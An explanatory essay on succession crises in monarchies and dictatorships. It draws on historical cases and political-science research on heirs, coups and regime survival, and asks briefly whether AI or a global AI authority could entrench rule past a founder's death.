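# Succession crises in entrenched regimes and whether AI could end them

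## Why replacing a ruler is dangerous

A succession crisis is a struggle over who rules next that endangers a regime or changes its direction. In a working democracy, voters settle the question on a known date. Kings, emperors and dictators mostly rule until they die or somebody removes them, and nobody can be sure beforehand who will follow or whether rivals will accept him. Succession crises have broken up empires, started civil wars and brought down dictatorships whose founders meant them to last. People now disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end these crises by preserving a founder's instructions, running the administration or choosing the successors.

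### Leaders, regimes and failed successions

A regime is the group and the rules through which a leader holds power, and it can outlast the leader. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime by the basic rules, formal or informal, that determine the group from which leaders can come and who influences the choice of leaders and policies.

Egypt and Iran show the difference between replacing a leader and replacing a regime. Islamist extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in the hope of ending his secular regime, but it survived. Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and governed with the same group under the same basic rules. In Iran in 1979, protesters drove out the Shah and his regime fell too. Clerics seized power, arrested most of the old office-holders still in the country and changed the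 rules about who could rise to power. Iran was an autocracy before and after, so anyone who counted only transitions to democracy would miss this change.

A leader's fall need not be a crisis for the regime. A failed succession can lead to the breakup of the state, a violent struggle within it, or a peaceful change of direction under the successor.

Succession conflicts can break up a state. The political scientist Jørgen Møller writes on OUPblog that the empires of Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Charlemagne all fell apart this way, Alexander's in fighting among his generals and the other two in fighting among the founders' grandsons. In other cases the state survives but goes through a civil war. When King John of England died in 1216, his heir was nine years old, and the boy's regent, William Marshal, had to fight a civil war in which the French crown prince tried to take the throne.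 Such a war can still destroy the state if outsiders exploit it. Two brothers were fighting over the Inca throne when Pizarro invaded in 1531, and their war hastened the empire's collapse.

A peaceful change of direction is easier to overlook, because the handover may go smoothly. *Successor's Dillemma* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2015) describes how the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, after the prince promised to keep the regime. Juan Carlos succeeded him as planned when Franco died in 1975, and soon turned Spain into a democracy. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party kept power after Stalin's death in 1953, but Nikita Khrushchev, who emerged as leader, soon denounced him. Neither country collapsed or fell into civil war. These successions failed only from the standpoint of a ruler with a directive, meaning an instruction or set of aims he wants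 others to follow after he is gone.

### The coordination problem

In a modern democracy the legislature, courts and agencies carry on when the head of government changes. Kokkonen and Sundell's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* compares that arrangement to a web, and an autocracy to an arch with the ruler as its keystone. Thomas Hobbes, who defended unchecked sovereignty, recognized this weakness of autocracy in 1651. He argued that because rulers are mortal, peace requires an "artificial eternity of life", which the right of succession supplies. But that right secures peace only to the extent that powerful people are ready to act on it.

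The political scientist John Herz analysed the problem of succession in 1952, and the economist Gordon Tullock did so again in his 1987 book *Autocracy*. Kokkonen and Sundell draw on both in *Delivering Stability* (2014) to distinguish a coordination problem from a crown-prince problem.

No ruler governs a state alone. He needs lords, generals, ministers or business leaders, and he keeps them loyal by sharing his income with them. They could use the power he gives them against him, but while he is healthy they have a selfish reason not to. They already live well under him, a plotter cannot be sure of winning, and whoever wins a struggle is likely to get rid of the losers.

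All this depends on the ruler being alive to reward his supporters. As he ages, he has fewer years left to keep his promises, and he cannot guarantee that anyone will honour them after his death. His supporters could still protect their positions by agreeing on the next ruler and backing him together. Without a known successor, they cannot agree whom to back, so each prepares for a fight. This coordination problem can arise even if nobody wants to fight. A general who would happily serve any of three candidates still has to gather troops and allies if he thinks the other generals are gathering theirs, which gives them a reason to continue.

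Some contenders will be tempted to seize power before the ruler dies. The leader of a successful coup becomes a focal point, someone people support because each expects the others to do the same. Possible heirs may also feel they have no safe alternative to seizing power. Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that where the line of succession is unclear, a contender who fails to take power can expect prison or death, and so has far more reason for ambition than he would if the succession were settled.

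The lack of a successor therefore endangers the living ruler as well as those he leaves behind. The political scientist Myron Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that the day of the crisis "casts a long shadow before". He saw personal dictatorship as a cycle of stable rule followed by a crisis, which ends in either a resolution or the dissolution of the political system.

### The crown-prince problem

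Naming an heir, the obvious remedy, can endanger the ruler. Herz called this the crown-prince problem. The heir takes power when the ruler dies, so he gains from an early death. He also attracts followers, since anyone thinking about the future wants his favour, and in time he may become strong enough to remove the ruler himself. If he had the ruler killed, he would then be the person responsible for punishing the murder. Tullock, in a passage that Li and colleagues quote, argues that a formally anointed successor has strong motives for assassination and "reasonable security that he will get away with it".

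Naming an heir solves the elite's coordination problem because everybody knows whom everybody else will back. But the same knowledge can help the heir overthrow the ruler. An ordinary plotter has to take risks to find out who would follow him, while a recognised heir already has a fair idea. Elizabeth I of England, who hesitated to name a successor, told the Scottish ambassador that her people "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed".

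In the mathematical model in *Last step to the throne* (Zhou, 2021), a ruler cannot escape the dangers of succession by naming an heir and keeping him weak. Let *S* be the heir's power relative to the ruler's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the heir challenges the ruler, he wins with probability *S*. If he waits and the ruler dies naturally, he secures the throne with probability *S* + *w* (capped at 1), where *w* is the protection that laws and institutions give to the handover. Increasing *S* therefore raises the heir's chances of a peaceful inheritance and of a successful coup by the same amount, until the inheritance is certain. A low *S* keeps the ruler safe, but other contenders may push the heir aside once the ruler dies. Only a larger *w* makes the inheritance safer without directly strengthening a coup.

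Having no heir is not obviously safer for the ruler either. Konrad and Mui (2017), in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*, modelled the choice and found that an appointed prince is a powerful threat to the king but can also shield him from other challengers. Even so, Møller writes that most authoritarian rulers today prefer not to groom a successor because they fear the crown-prince problem. They leave the coordination problem to those who survive them. That problem is likely to be worst in a personalist dictatorship, where one person holds power rather than a party, army or royal house. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) reports that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in himself is especially likely to cause a regime crisis.

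### Why the heir's age matters

Tullock's solution was to pick an heir young enough to be patient. "The son is wise to simply wait for his father to die", he wrote. Some arithmetic, using numbers assumed for simplicity, shows the strength of this argument. Suppose the ruler is 60 and everyone lives to 75. A coup succeeds half the time, and the plotter dies if it fails. Each possible heir cares only about how many years he will rule.

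Suppose a ruler has 15 years left, his possible successors will each live to 75, and a coup succeeds half the time. A 30-year-old heir who waits will rule for 30 years. A coup now would give him an even chance of ruling for 45, or 22.5 years on average, so he waits. If the heir is instead the ruler's 57-year-old brother, waiting gives him only 3 years in power. A coup would give him an even chance of 18, or 9 years on average, so he strikes now.

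In general, an heir of age *a* gets 60 − *a* years by waiting and *p* × (75 − *a*) years by striking, where *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds. If *p* is one half, the two are equal at age 45, and only older heirs gain by striking. The heir of 30 should strike only if his chance of success is above two in three, while the brother needs only a chance above one in six.

The example ignores, among other things, that princes live comfortably and that some are fond of their relatives, which makes waiting more attractive at any age. More seriously, it ignores that the inheritance may not be certain. If the heir of 30 thinks the ruler is more than 25% likely to disinherit him, waiting is worth less than 22.5 years and he too should strike.

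An heir's fear of dismissal is reasonable. Zhou counts 27 crown princes in Chinese history since 221 BC who lost their title, and either the monarch who took it away or the next one executed 21 of them. On this account, conflict can break out even if the heir isn't especially greedy. The ruler watches the heir for signs of strength, and the heir, fearing dismissal, may attack before he has a good chance of winning. In Zhou's model the danger is greatest in the middle of the relationship, because a new heir is too weak to worry anyone and a dying ruler has no reason to replace the only person who can keep the regime going. In a passage that Econlib (2009) reprinted, Tullock also warned ambitious officials that if one of them seems able to overthrow the dictator, the dictator has probably noticed and is about to get rid of him.

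Relatives close to a ruler's own age have threatened his hold on power. Jason Brownlee's *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007) lists three challenges by relatives. A brother of Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, plotted to seize power in the mid-1930s, and the regime kept posting him abroad. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983. Teodoro Obiang Nguema of Equatorial Guinea overthrew his uncle in 1979. Obiang was eighteen years younger than his uncle, young enough to wait for the succession, so closeness in age does not explain every challenge.

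### Four rules for choosing the next ruler

European monarchies tried several rules of succession between 1000 and 1800, and Kokkonen and Sundell compare how they dealt with the two problems.

Electing kings was common around the year 1000, for instance in Anglo-Saxon England, in France under the Capetians and in the Holy Roman Empire. The electors were mainly members of the elite, and they chose chiefly from a royal family. War seems to have been the reason for election. Electors could pick a grown man able to command an army, at a time when the whole elite might lose its position after a defeat, as England's did after the Norman Conquest. An elected king also had no crown prince to fear. But nobody knew who would come next until the electors had chosen, so the coordination problem remained.

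Under appointment, the ruler names whomever he likes as heir. Peter the Great made this the law in Russia, and Montesquieu judged that it left the throne "as tottering as the succession is arbitrary". Appointing an heir solves the coordination problem in theory, but monarchs put off the decision or changed their minds until people could reasonably disagree about who the rightful heir was. Such confusion led to the Norman invasion of 1066. An appointed heir also knows that the ruler can replace him. Mao Zedong turned on two designated successors, Liu Shaoqi and then Lin Biao, over alleged plans to take power early. Appointment does let the ruler choose when to name an heir, so he can wait until he finds a candidate too weak to threaten him.

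Inheritance by brothers, which historians call agnatic seniority, was the custom mainly in Slavic countries such as Piast Poland and Kievan Rus. The throne went to the ruler's eldest brother, then to each younger brother in turn, and then to the eldest brother's eldest surviving son. This solved the coordination problem, because everyone knew who was next, and he was normally an adult who could lead the defence of the realm. But it made the crown-prince problem acute, because the next in line, like the 57-year-old brother in the example, was usually only a little younger than the king and had others waiting behind him.

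Primogeniture is the rule that the ruler's eldest child, usually the eldest son, inherits. It automatically names one heir, who is a generation younger than the king. The heir's youth reassures both the king and the elite, since a young heir can promise the elite many years of continued rewards. Kokkonen and Sundell regard primogeniture as a compromise that solves the coordination problem and eases the crown-prince problem. Domestic rivals deposed a much smaller share of monarchs under primogeniture than under election or inheritance by brothers.

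Hereditary succession selects rulers by birth, which is a poor test of ability. Rousseau remarked that men had preferred to risk "children, monstrosities, or imbeciles" on the throne rather than dispute the choice of good kings. It regularly produced child kings. The regency for King John's nine-year-old heir, Henry III, had to make a string of concessions and reconfirm Magna Carta repeatedly. Hereditary succession also needs a supply of sons. The Capetians passed the French crown from father to son for some 300 years, until their direct male line died out in 1328. A dispute over whether a claim could pass through a woman then led to the Hundred Years' War.

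In Zhou's model, a fixed order of succession protects the heir, who has less to fear from the ruler and so less reason to strike. But it also takes away the ruler's control over timing, and conflict may break out at once if the order picks somebody who is already powerful. That risk is small with an infant son and large with a brother who has his own army. Outside monarchies, family succession is harder because people no longer take family rule for granted. Mubarak tried to prepare a son for the presidency of Egypt and failed, though Hafez al-Assad spent six years building support for his son Bashar in Syria and succeeded.

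### The question of a global AI authority

A global AI authority would be an international body with the power to control advanced AI and enforce its rules on states. People have proposed such a body, but none exists. They have opposite reasons for asking whether it could outlast its founders. Some want it to prevent disasters, which would require its rules to hold for generations, through many changes of leadership in the authority and in the states behind it. Others fear that it would become a tyranny. They point out that entrenched regimes have sometimes fallen or softened when rulers died, and that an authority controlling the most capable AI might use it to prevent such change. The result could be lock-in, in which some important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change. Both groups need to know whether the coordination problem and the crown-prince problem would arise in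 such a body, and whether AI could remove them.

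## The view that succession is the main weakness of entrenched rule

On one view, succession is the main weakness of entrenched rule. A regime that controls the army, the police and the press can survive famine, economic failure and the hatred of most of its subjects, but it cannot prevent its leader's death. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005) about the prospect of a lasting totalitarian world order, said that for totalitarian states "succession is the key to longevity".

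### Empires without an agreed heir

Alexander the Great died in Babylon in 323 BC, aged thirty-two, leaving an empire that reached from Greece to the Indus. Macedonian custom required a king from the royal family and gave the army and the nobles a say in choosing him, but did not rank the candidates. Neither of the two main candidates could govern. One was Alexander's half-brother Arrhidaeus, an adult whom ancient writers describe as mentally unfit, and the other was the unborn child of Alexander's wife Roxane. The infantry acclaimed Arrhidaeus. The cavalry and most of the senior officers wanted to wait for the baby, and the two sides nearly fought before they agreed to have both as kings, with the general Perdiccas as regent.

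The generals held the real power. They had divided the provinces among themselves and now had soldiers and taxes of their own. No general could safely give these up, because he could not trust the regent or the others to leave him alone afterwards. Ptolemy, the governor of Egypt, seized Alexander's body and began to act independently. Perdiccas invaded Egypt to stop him but failed to get his army across the Nile, and his own officers killed him. Later contenders killed Arrhidaeus and then Alexander's son, who was in his early teens. With the royal family gone, no general had a better claim than any other, and the survivors took the title of king in separate states that were never reunited.

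Rome had the opposite problem, with too many plausible candidates. Legally, the emperor was a magistrate who held an unusual set of powers from the Senate, so the office had no heir. In practice, it stayed in the family of Augustus, the first emperor, for a century. The last of the family to rule, Nero, killed himself in AD 68 and left no son. Galba, a governor in Spain, took power with the Senate's approval, but he was about seventy and childless, and he refused to pay the palace guard a bonus that an ally had promised in his name. In January 69 he tried to settle the succession by adopting a young aristocrat called Piso. This enraged Otho, a supporter who had expected to be chosen, and he bribed the guard. Five days after the adoption, soldiers killed Galba and Piso.

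By then the legions on the Rhine had acclaimed their own commander, Vitellius. He defeated Otho in April, the eastern legions put forward Vespasian in July, and Vespasian's supporters took Rome in December. Tacitus wrote that the war had revealed a secret of the empire, that an emperor could come from somewhere other than Rome. Any general with enough legions was now a candidate. The struggle was violent, but the state survived it. Vespasian had two sons, an advantage the other three lacked, and the elder, Titus, was already a commander. Titus succeeded his father in 79 without a fight.

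The gap reopened in 235, when soldiers murdered the emperor Severus Alexander. Over the next half-century, more than twenty men held the title with some degree of recognition, and most of them died violently, often killed by their own troops. A general who won a battle became a threat to the emperor, because his soldiers could hope for a bonus if they acclaimed him. Once they had, the emperor would try to kill him even if he declined the title. Rulers in Gaul and Palmyra held large parts of the empire for some years, but the emperor Aurelian had won them back by 274.

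Diocletian, who took power in 284, tried to end the cycle with a plan for succession. He shared the empire with a colleague and gave each of them a junior emperor who would later move up. The two seniors retired in 305 and the juniors replaced them. A year later one of the new seniors died at York, and his troops acclaimed his son Constantine, whom the plan had passed over. The rule was clear, but the soldiers who made emperors still preferred a commander's son. Civil wars continued on and off until 324.

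The Mongols also had a succession rule. A Great Khan had to descend from Genghis Khan and win election by the *kurultai*, an assembly of princes and commanders. When Genghis's grandson Möngke died on campaign in China in 1259, three of his brothers held great power. Kublai commanded an army in China, Ariq Böke governed the Mongolian homeland, and Hulagu was conquering Syria. Custom did not rank brothers or settle which assembly counted if there were two. In 1260 Kublai's supporters elected him at his headquarters, while Ariq Böke's supporters elected Ariq Böke in Mongolia.

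Kublai controlled the Chinese grain that fed the Mongol capital, and he forced his brother to surrender in 1264. His victory did not reunite the empire. Hulagu, who had sided with Kublai, was by then at war with Berke, the khan of the steppe north of the Black Sea and the Caspian, and the khans in Russia, Persia and Central Asia soon governed for themselves. The dispute also affected the frontier in Syria. Hulagu withdrew most of his army after Möngke's death, and the Mamluks, the slave-soldiers who ruled Egypt, destroyed the force he left behind.

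*Storm from the Steppes* (Smith, 2025) argues that empires kept this dangerous custom because of the way steppe armies fought. Their horsemen could travel great distances, strike settled states by surprise and leave for another leader if the plunder ran out. Only a capable adult with a record of victories could hold such a coalition together, so the empires needed a custom that let strong men compete. This competition also made reigns shorter. In Smith's data on more than 300 Eurasian dynasties between 1000 and 1799, rulers averaged just over 15 years on the throne where sons normally followed fathers and only about 6 years elsewhere.

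Smith scored each dynasty's reliance on steppe cavalry as none, partial or full. Dynasties were about 30 percentage points less likely to practise father-to-son succession for each step up this scale. Steppe conquerors also replaced dynasties that had calmer successions than their own. A regime with armed rivals may therefore endanger itself by using the succession rule that would make it most stable at home.

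### What a fixed rule was worth in Europe

Smooth successions attract less attention than disastrous ones, so famous disasters cannot show how often successions fail. To measure this, Kokkonen and Sundell recorded how 961 monarchs in 42 European states left the throne between 1000 and 1800, and which rule of succession each state had at the time. They count a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war, but not if a foreign power removed him.

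| | Primogeniture | Election | Inheritance by brothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to the successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

The differences are large, and they remain under a narrower definition of deposition. An older reference work, *Dynasties of the World*, leaves out murders and nearly all deaths in civil wars, and its shares are 8%, 21% and 43%.

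Primogeniture became more common over the same centuries in which parliaments spread and states grew stronger, so those changes could explain some of the difference in the raw percentages. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used survival analysis, which compares the risk of deposition among monarchs who have so far kept their thrones for equally long. A king who dies naturally after ten years counts as having kept his throne for ten years, with no assumption about what would have happened to him later. After adjusting only for the general trend over time, they found that the risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election, and 98% higher under inheritance by brothers.

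With added controls for parliaments, the branch of Christianity, the threat from foreign enemies and how long a state had existed, the risk of deposition was still 63% lower under primogeniture than under election. Inheritance by brothers no longer differed clearly from election on the paper's own definition of deposition, but it still did on the narrower one.

These models compare different countries, which differ in ways that no list of controls can capture. Stricter models compare monarchs only with others in the same state, so in practice they rely on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. In these models, primogeniture cut the risk by 66% compared with election, and inheritance by brothers made it about 2.6 times as high. Parliaments roughly halved the risk in the comparison between countries but made no visible difference within countries.

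Part of the explanation seems to be that sons are more patient than brothers, as Tullock's argument implies. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by sons. This figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the heir is identified by who took over afterwards, and a rebel who removes a king seldom gives the crown to the king's son. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if sons were no more patient than brothers. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge the problem and do not treat the result as definitive.

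They conclude that the crown-prince problem threatens rulers more than the coordination problem does, so a ruler is better off with no clear successor than with one his own age. That may be right for the ruler, but their data only cover what happened to monarchs during their reigns, and much of the harm from lacking an heir comes after the monarch dies. A regime might reasonably accept more risk to the king to avoid a war after his death.

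Two other features of the study somewhat weaken the case for primogeniture. First, kings who were already secure may have been the ones able to introduce it. Comparing monarchs within a state does not rule this out, because a dynasty could have grown stronger shortly before it changed the law. Second, the study counts a new rule only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch kept the throne for a year. This sensibly excludes laws that existed only on paper, but it also excludes attempts at primogeniture that failed at once.

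A later study by Kokkonen and Sundell, which Opalo recommends in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, gives better evidence that successions themselves cause violence. It covers 28 states over 800 years. Because plotters may murder a king when the country is already close to war, the study uses natural deaths, whose timing nobody chooses. Successions after these deaths still raised the risk of civil war substantially. In their 2022 book with Møller, which covers 27 monarchies, they found that states with primogeniture had fewer civil wars at such successions.

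Primogeniture may also have helped states survive. Of the 19 states that used it throughout, 10 were still independent at the end of the period. Only Mallorca was conquered, and the other eight joined larger states peacefully, nearly all through dynastic unions. All 11 states that kept to election or inheritance by brothers lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Geography accounts for some of this difference. Most of the nine, including Byzantium, Serbia, Wallachia and Kiev, lay in the path of Ottoman or Mongol armies, and a better rule of succession might not have saved them.

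Adopting primogeniture also made it more likely at first that foreign enemies would depose a state's monarchs, and the rule took some 200 to 300 years to become an advantage. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that inexperienced or inept kings hurt war efforts, while the benefits of domestic peace built up slowly. This fits Smith's account of the steppe.

A small comparison of modern absolute monarchies is consistent with the European data. Kokkonen and Sundell looked at 44 monarchs in nine states who took the throne after 1900. When they wrote, no monarch in the three states with primogeniture (Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco) had lost the throne by force, while at least one had been deposed in each of the other six states. With so few states, other differences between them could easily explain the pattern.

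### China's different solution

Arrangements other than primogeniture could also work. Wang (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, points out that much of what scholars believe about how states develop comes from European history. The Catholic Church allowed a European king only one wife at a time and made divorce very difficult, which limited the number of rival sons but left many kings with no son. China solved this shortage of heirs by letting an emperor have as many concubines as he could afford.

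In Wang's dataset of Chinese rulers from 221 BC to 1911, described in Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, emperors had an average of 7.57 spouses and 6.97 sons, and over 80% had at least one son. They could also choose which son succeeded them. Where the throne passed by inheritance, the first-born son succeeded in only 44.62% of cases. Wang thinks the younger sons who succeeded in the other cases were probably more competent, although the data do not measure ability.

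Chinese rulers stayed in power about as long as European ones. Their chance of deposition fell below 30% after the seventeenth century, while in Europe it stayed around 30% until the nineteenth. In the Islamic world it reached almost 60% in the eighteenth century. The European figure is much higher than the 16% that Kokkonen and Sundell found under primogeniture, which most European monarchies had adopted by then, so the two datasets probably count depositions differently. The comparison within Wang's data is more reliable, and it suggests that a ruler could choose among heirs and still be reasonably secure.

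Heirs suffered for some of that security, as the fate of the 27 crown princes in Zhou's count shows. Long reigns did not bring economic success either, and late imperial China stagnated for a long time. China is mixed evidence for the view that succession is the main weakness of entrenched rule. It confirms that rulers needed a workable way to produce heirs, but also shows that an autocracy could find one without copying Europe's.

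### Successors who changed course

Kings mostly wanted their families to keep the throne. A ruler with a directive wants his successors to carry it out, which a secure handover does not guarantee. Franco's Spain is the best example, because Franco prepared so thoroughly. A 1947 law declared Spain a kingdom and gave him the right to name its next king. He chose Juan Carlos, and relied on his closest associate, Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, to run the government and make sure the future king kept his promise to preserve the regime. Basque separatists killed Carrero Blanco in 1973, two years before Franco died.

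In 1976 King Juan Carlos appointed as prime minister Adolfo Suárez, who had recently headed the regime's official political movement. That November the parliament that Franco had created voted 425 to 59 for a reform that abolished it, and Spaniards elected a new one in June 1977. Everybody had known who the heir was, and he had waited for his turn, so neither the coordination problem nor the crown-prince problem ended the regime. It ended because Juan Carlos chose to dismantle the system, using authority from Franco that would have been enough to hold it together.

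Stalin made no such preparations. When he died in March 1953, the Communist Party's rules gave its Central Committee the right to choose leaders, but for decades Stalin had decided who sat on it. Four men had serious claims. Georgy Malenkov became premier, Lavrentiy Beria controlled the security police, Nikita Khrushchev ran the party's central office, and Vyacheslav Molotov had been a senior figure since Lenin's time. The others feared Beria most, and they had him arrested in June with the army's help and shot in December. Khrushchev pushed Malenkov out as premier in 1955 and defeated Malenkov, Molotov and their allies in 1957.

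The struggle to succeed Stalin killed a few men at the top, but the Soviet state stayed whole, unlike Yugoslavia, which broke up violently about a decade after Tito's death. The party did change how it ruled. It released prisoners from the labour camps, ended mass killing and, in Khrushchev's 1956 speech, condemned Stalin's crimes before its own delegates.

Mao chose Hua Guofeng as his successor, and Hua led the party, the government and the military after Mao died in September 1976. Hua's rivals were the radicals around Mao's widow, known as the Gang of Four, and older revolutionaries such as Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed that spring. Hua and senior military leaders arrested the Gang of Four within a month. Deng returned to office in 1977 and had displaced Hua by 1981. Hua's only formal claim to the succession was Mao's nomination, which meant little to veterans who had fought in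 the revolution when Hua was a junior official. The party remained in power, and under Deng it allowed private business and moved towards a market economy.

### Why a world government might lack this weakness

Caplan built his argument on the last two cases. The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, Soviet repression eased greatly after Stalin, and China changed direction after Mao. Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was an accident. If it was an accident, future totalitarians could learn from these regimes and last far longer.

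Caplan's answer depends on the existence of freer countries. A totalitarian state has to keep up with its rivals in technology, weapons and production. To do this, it must let some of its people study, trade with and visit those rivals, and the people it trusts with this work often become its leaders. They discover that life is better elsewhere and lose faith in the system they are about to inherit. A regime could prevent this by isolating its future leaders, but then it would fall dangerously behind. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma.

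Two developments would free a regime from it. Under a world government, there would be no freer country to fall behind or learn from, so the regime could isolate everyone. And a technology that solved the succession problem would make the next generation's beliefs matter less. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which summarises his later chapter, lists technologies that could stabilise such a regime, including ways to extend leaders' lives, improve surveillance and engineer people's behaviour.

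The chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) includes an estimate that people often misquote. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave it as a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours describes the figure as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and considers that much too high, because most long-lasting forms would not be truly perpetual. But a regime that fell after 1,500 years would satisfy Caplan's definition, so the objection does not fully apply to his estimate.

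Caplan also argued that exaggerated fears of disaster could become the reason for creating a world government. He suggested that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". 80,000 Hours agrees that this danger exists but thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, because countries need to coordinate against catastrophes. It does not claim to know how to weigh the danger of unification against that need.

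One difficulty with the argument is that Caplan has given more than one reason why successors soften, and these reasons lead to different predictions about a world government. Caplan (2010) attributed the Soviet collapse to "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev" who were unwilling to kill enough people to stay in power. On Econlib (2009) he wrote that with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, communism "could have lasted forever". When a reader later asked why successors so often lose their nerve, he gave an explanation based on selection in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. Revolutions bring fanatics to the top who are willing to take enormous risks. Once the regime is stable, a political career attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the fanatics after two generations. Another reader added that a founding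 dictator removes anyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so nobody like him is left when he dies.

If leaders soften because they have seen freer countries, a world government would end the softening. But if they soften because stable regimes attract careerists, the softening would continue, perhaps more strongly, since the regime would face no foreign enemy. The Soviet Union had both freer rivals and an ageing class of careerists, so we cannot use its history to distinguish between the two explanations. Caplan's warning about political unification depends on the first explanation being the main one.

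North Korea fits neither well. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and rules next to a far richer and freer South Korea, yet he has kept the system his grandfather built since taking power in 2011 as the third ruler of his family. Caplan's reader suggested that a family dynasty can bring up its heirs to be brutal. Caplan replied that hereditary rule selects least for hunger for power, and that hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully. If he is right, the succession rule that best protected European kings from their rivals is a poor way to preserve a founder's directive, though the Kims have so far been an exception.

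### What the struggles after Stalin and Mao were about

Caplan called China "amazingly lucky" to get a pragmatist like Deng when Mao died. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, the historian Joseph Torigian (2023) disputes the account of succession behind this remark. He argues that Khrushchev and Deng won the struggles after Stalin and Mao by intrigue and by gaining the support of the military and the security services. The usual account is that these were fights between reformers and hardliners, which the two men won because more of the elite liked their policies.

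Torigian described the Soviet contest in an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*. In 1957 a majority of the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, tried to remove Khrushchev because they thought he was making himself a new dictator. Torigian believes the evidence proves them right. Khrushchev had good relations with the KGB security police and with Georgy Zhukov, a war hero and the defence minister. He gave Zhukov police files on his opponents' part in Stalin's crimes, though he had taken part in such crimes himself. Zhukov summoned an emergency meeting of the Central Committee and opened it by accusing Khrushchev's opponents of wanting to bring the purges back.

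The two sides disagreed much less about policy than this suggests. The leaders agreed that they had to move away from Stalin's practices. Molotov, whom historians usually treat as the defender of Stalinism, supported most of the decisions to clear the names of Stalin's victims. He accepted that the party should admit Stalin's mistakes and objected only to the claim that Stalin had done nothing right. By 1957 Khrushchev had returned to a fairly favourable view of Stalin. The party cleared no further victims after he defeated his rivals, which suggests that the rivals had not been holding the process back.

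Torigian's account of China is similar. Hua Guofeng already believed that the party had to change drastically to save the revolution, and he took consultation with his colleagues more seriously than Deng did. Deng later spread the story that Hua had opposed reform. Deng's real advantages were his seniority, his record as a commander in the civil war and his hold over the military. He was also ready to bend the party's vague rules, and he once met dozens of people to arrange Hua's removal while Hua was abroad. Deng remained a strongman in power, and the party's top committee did not meet because he did not want other veterans to have a chance to speak.

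This evidence suggests that China needed less luck than Caplan supposed, since Hua, Mao's own choice of successor, also wanted change. But it still needed some, because the Gang of Four were the kind of candidates Caplan feared, and China's course might have been very different if they had arrested Hua. Torigian does not call the reforms inevitable. Chinese leaders disagreed about how far and how fast to go, and many were unsure which path was right.

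Torigian's version is in one respect more discouraging than Caplan's for a ruler who wants his directive to outlast him. Mao could not have protected the Cultural Revolution, his last great campaign, simply by choosing a better man than Deng, because most of the surviving elite had concluded that it was a disaster. Torigian thinks that even Mao knew this. In 1975 Mao asked Deng to repair the damage, then turned on him for going too far. Mao's power to dismiss people kept the policy in place while he lived, and his death removed that obstacle to reversing it, whoever won the contest that followed.

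Torigian also explains why these contests did not become civil wars. Communist leaders had given their lives to the party and cared more about the regime's survival than about their own position, so those who lost a struggle did not start a new revolution. When Deng moved against Hua, prominent figures urged Hua to resist, and as head of the party and the military he could have put up a serious fight. But he had watched decades of infighting damage the party, and he chose to let Deng win.

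## The view that established regimes usually survive their leaders

Hua Guofeng gave up power because he wanted the party to last, but most regimes may not need such devotion to survive a ruler's death. The ministers, generals and officials a dictator leaves behind owe their positions to the regime, and a fight over the succession would put those positions at risk. On this view, self-interest is usually enough to keep these people united, and the famous collapses are exceptions.

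### Seventy-nine deaths in office

The main evidence comes from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*. They examined all 79 authoritarian leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and checked whether the regime was still in place afterwards. Their definition of a regime is close to the one that Geddes and colleagues used for their data on 280 autocratic regimes. The two political scientists set out their results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

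| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |
| Leader's average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |
| New autocracy, where the regime fell | 70% | 54% |

About 69 of the 79 regimes were intact a year after the leader's death, and about 60 after five years. Of the ten or so that fell within a year, roughly seven gave way to another dictatorship and three to a democracy. Mass protests were also much rarer after a leader died than after one left office in another way.

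Uzbekistan was the case in the news when the study came out. Islam Karimov had ruled since independence in 1991, and rumours that he was gravely ill led to much speculation about chaos. He died in September 2016. Power went without a fight to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, although the constitution named the chairman of the Senate.

The gap between 87% and 43% exaggerates how safe a ruler's death is for the regime, because the other exits include coups and revolutions, and people who overthrow a leader often mean to overthrow his regime as well. The Shah, for example, left Iran in 1979 because his regime was already falling. The figures for coups are also partly circular, since any leader removed by a coup leaves in a year with a coup.

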